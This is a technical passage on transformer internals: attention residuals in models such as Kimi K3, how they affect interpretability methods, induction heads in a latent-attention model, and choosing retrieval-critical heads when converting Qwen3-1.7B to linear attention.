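The usual residual stream adds up everything that earlier layers have written. Let $v_0$ be the token's starting vector and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ the outputs of the attention parts and MLPs in order, counted separately. The input to part $l$ is then

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} v_i$$

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, argue that this sum keeps growing with depth, so each layer's output becomes a smaller share of it. Their method, which Kimi K3 uses, gives each part its own weights for the earlier outputs:

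$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i \to l} = \frac{e^{\,w_l \cdot \text{Norm}(v_i)}}{\sum_{m=0}^{l-1} e^{\,w_l \cdot \text{Norm}(v_m)}}$$

This is an attention look-up across layers instead of tokens. The normalised outputs serve as keys and the unnormalised outputs as values. The query $w_l$ is a learned vector that is the same for every token. Raschka points out in *Attention Residuals* that the weights can still differ between tokens because the keys do.

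Suppose a token's starting vector is (1, 0) and the first two outputs are (0, 2) and (2, 2). In an ordinary model, the next part receives the sum of all three, (3, 4). With weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, it receives (0.4, 1.6), which comes mostly from the first output. The part after that can weigh the same outputs differently.

Keeping every output separate takes a lot of memory, so large models group their layers into blocks. Kimi K3 has seven blocks of 12 layers and one of 9. Within a block, outputs add up as usual. The input to each part of a layer is a weighted sum of at most nine vectors, which are the starting vector, the totals of the completed blocks and the running total of the current block. The model computes 186 of these weighted sums per token, two in each layer except the first, which has one, and one more before the logits.

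### What this changes in the residual stream

With attention residuals, a later layer can ignore an earlier output by giving it a small weight, so no component has to cancel it. The output remains available to layers further up, which can still give it a large weight.

The logits are affected too. Leaving normalisation aside, they become

$$\text{logits} = \sum_B \alpha_B\, b_B W_U$$

where $b_B$ is the starting vector or the total of one block, and $\alpha_B$ is its weight in the final choice. A head's direct contribution to a logit therefore has to be multiplied by the weight of its block, which can vary from token to token. The same applies to the paths that Elhage and colleagues counted. The paths still exist, but each one now also depends on the weights that layers give to earlier blocks. A composition score calculated only from the matrices of two heads cannot show how strongly the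 first head's output reaches the second.

Ablation also becomes harder to interpret. Removing a head changes the total of its block, which can change the weights of all the blocks. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) separates these two effects mathematically. Within one block of K3, the older description of a head's output still applies, because the outputs there are added.

The layers are more selective in some models than in others. Su measured this with a number that equals 1 if all the weight falls on one vector and 9 if it is spread evenly over nine. In a 24-layer model with eight blocks, this number averaged 3.62 in the final choice before the logits. In K3 itself, Su found that the queries depended mainly on a small share of their 7,168 entries. By one measure, they used the equivalent of about 603 entries on average, although this doesn't mean that 603 would be enough.

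In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) report much less selective weights. In the deep layers of their 28-layer model, the largest weight was about 0.2. Their version also made larger models worse. With 7.6 billion parameters, perplexity was 18.58, compared with 17.43 for an ordinary residual stream. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding that attention residuals improve models of every size they tested.

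The likely reason is that the two teams tested different designs. Luo and colleagues wrote their own version, in which each layer weighs earlier running totals instead of separate outputs. Neighbouring totals share most of their content, so favouring one over another makes little difference. Su's version weighs separate block totals, as K3 does, and it lowered the loss from 2.997 to 2.974 nats in a model with half a billion parameters. That supports Chen and colleagues, although the gain is small.

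The method has spread beyond Moonshot. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses it with blocks of four layers. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) gives each choice several sets of weights, so different parts of a vector can come from different layers, much as several heads let a token draw on different words.

DeepSeek V4 instead keeps several residual streams for each token. Each layer reads a mixture of the streams and adds its output to them in varying proportions. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) treats both this design and attention residuals as forms of memory. Attention residuals keep earlier layers' outputs as separate entries, while DeepSeek's streams merge them into a memory of fixed size. This difference resembles the one between full and linear attention. Neither design directly changes which tokens a head attends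 to, a point that *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) makes about attention residuals.

### Induction heads with compressed keys and values

Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 use grouped-query attention, so the earlier results on attention sinks, retrieval heads and heads for maths already apply to models with shared keys and values. There is much less evidence for the other designs.

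S and colleagues looked for known types of attention heads in a latent-attention model with 114 million parameters and 24 layers of 8 heads. They found five induction heads, all in layer 12. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared in earlier layers, as the induction circuit requires. The researchers suggest that induction heads are concentrated in one layer because they all depend on the same compressed vector.

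This explanation is only a guess. The researchers trained one model once and had no ordinary model of the same size and training to compare it with. The induction heads were also weak by the researchers' own measure, scoring 0.19 to 0.25, while the strongest previous-token heads scored above 0.94. The researchers measured these scores on simple children's stories, which contain fewer exact repeats than the blocks of random tokens used in other studies.

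They also trained simple classifiers to read information from the compressed vectors. In layer 12, these could tell whether a token referred to a character in the story with 95.5% accuracy, the same as classifiers that used the full vector. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 73.4% for the token's identity, and from 37.2% to 21.7% for its position, sorted into 16 ranges. Chance would be 6.25% for position, so some information about it remains, though S and colleagues describe 21.7% as barely above chance.

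Other design changes could alter the induction circuit. Marin's base model, released in November 2026, mixes each token's key with the keys of the three tokens before it. Olsson and colleagues had used a similar change to let a single layer do induction, so an induction head in a model like Marin's may not need a separate previous-token head.

### Choosing which heads keep full attention

Tan and colleagues used what researchers had learned about heads to design a model. They wanted to convert most of Qwen3-1.7B to linear attention without losing its ability to retrieve information from long texts. They chose the kind of attention separately for each head, whereas Kimi K3 uses one kind throughout each layer.

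To find the heads that retrieval depends on, they used activation patching. They took prompts with a hidden number or other string, $x$, and made copies with a different answer, $x'$. Let $m$ be the logit of the original answer minus that of the other one. A head's importance is then

$$\frac{m(x) - m(x \text{ with the head's output from } x')}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

A value of 1 means that patching this head alone has as much effect as changing the whole prompt. The researchers held the outputs of later attention layers fixed so other heads could not make up for the change. They then used path patching to find earlier heads whose outputs fed into the important ones.

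Of the 448 heads, 29 were critical for retrieval, with an importance of at least 0.01, and 407 had almost no effect. Ten layers contained heads of both kinds. Switching off the few most important heads made the model fail most retrieval tests, while switching off the same number of random heads did little harm. Wu and colleagues had also found, using a different measure, that only a small share of heads retrieve.

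Tan and colleagues kept full attention in a quarter of the heads, converted the rest to linear attention and trained the model further. The table shows how accurately the model retrieved a single hidden item under five ways of choosing which heads kept full attention.

| Heads that kept full attention | 16,000 to 32,000 tokens | 64,000 to 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The same positions in every layer | 85.6% | 62.6% |
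| Random, the same number in every layer | 87.1% | 65.3% |
| Random across the whole model | 59.4% | 33.0% |
| The most important in each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% |
| The most important across the whole model | 98.7% | 81.7% |

The comparison somewhat favours the last two methods, because the researchers chose the heads using shorter versions of the same retrieval tests. But keeping full attention in the most important heads also gave better results on harder knowledge, maths and programming tests, averaging 31.7% compared with 28.7% for keeping it in the same positions in every layer. When only an eighth of the heads kept full attention, having at least one of them in every layer helped.

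These results don't show that Kimi K3's layer-by-layer arrangement is a mistake. Qwen3-1.7B had already developed retrieval heads in many layers before the conversion, so switching a whole layer to linear attention could destroy some of them. A model trained with linear-attention layers from the start can develop its retrieval heads in the layers that use full attention.

Neither study looked for copy suppression or the circuit that chooses between names. In linear layers, researchers would need new ways to search for familiar heads, because prefix-matching and retrieval scores rely on attention weights that linear heads do not compute. Ablation and activation patching still work there, since they act on a head's output.
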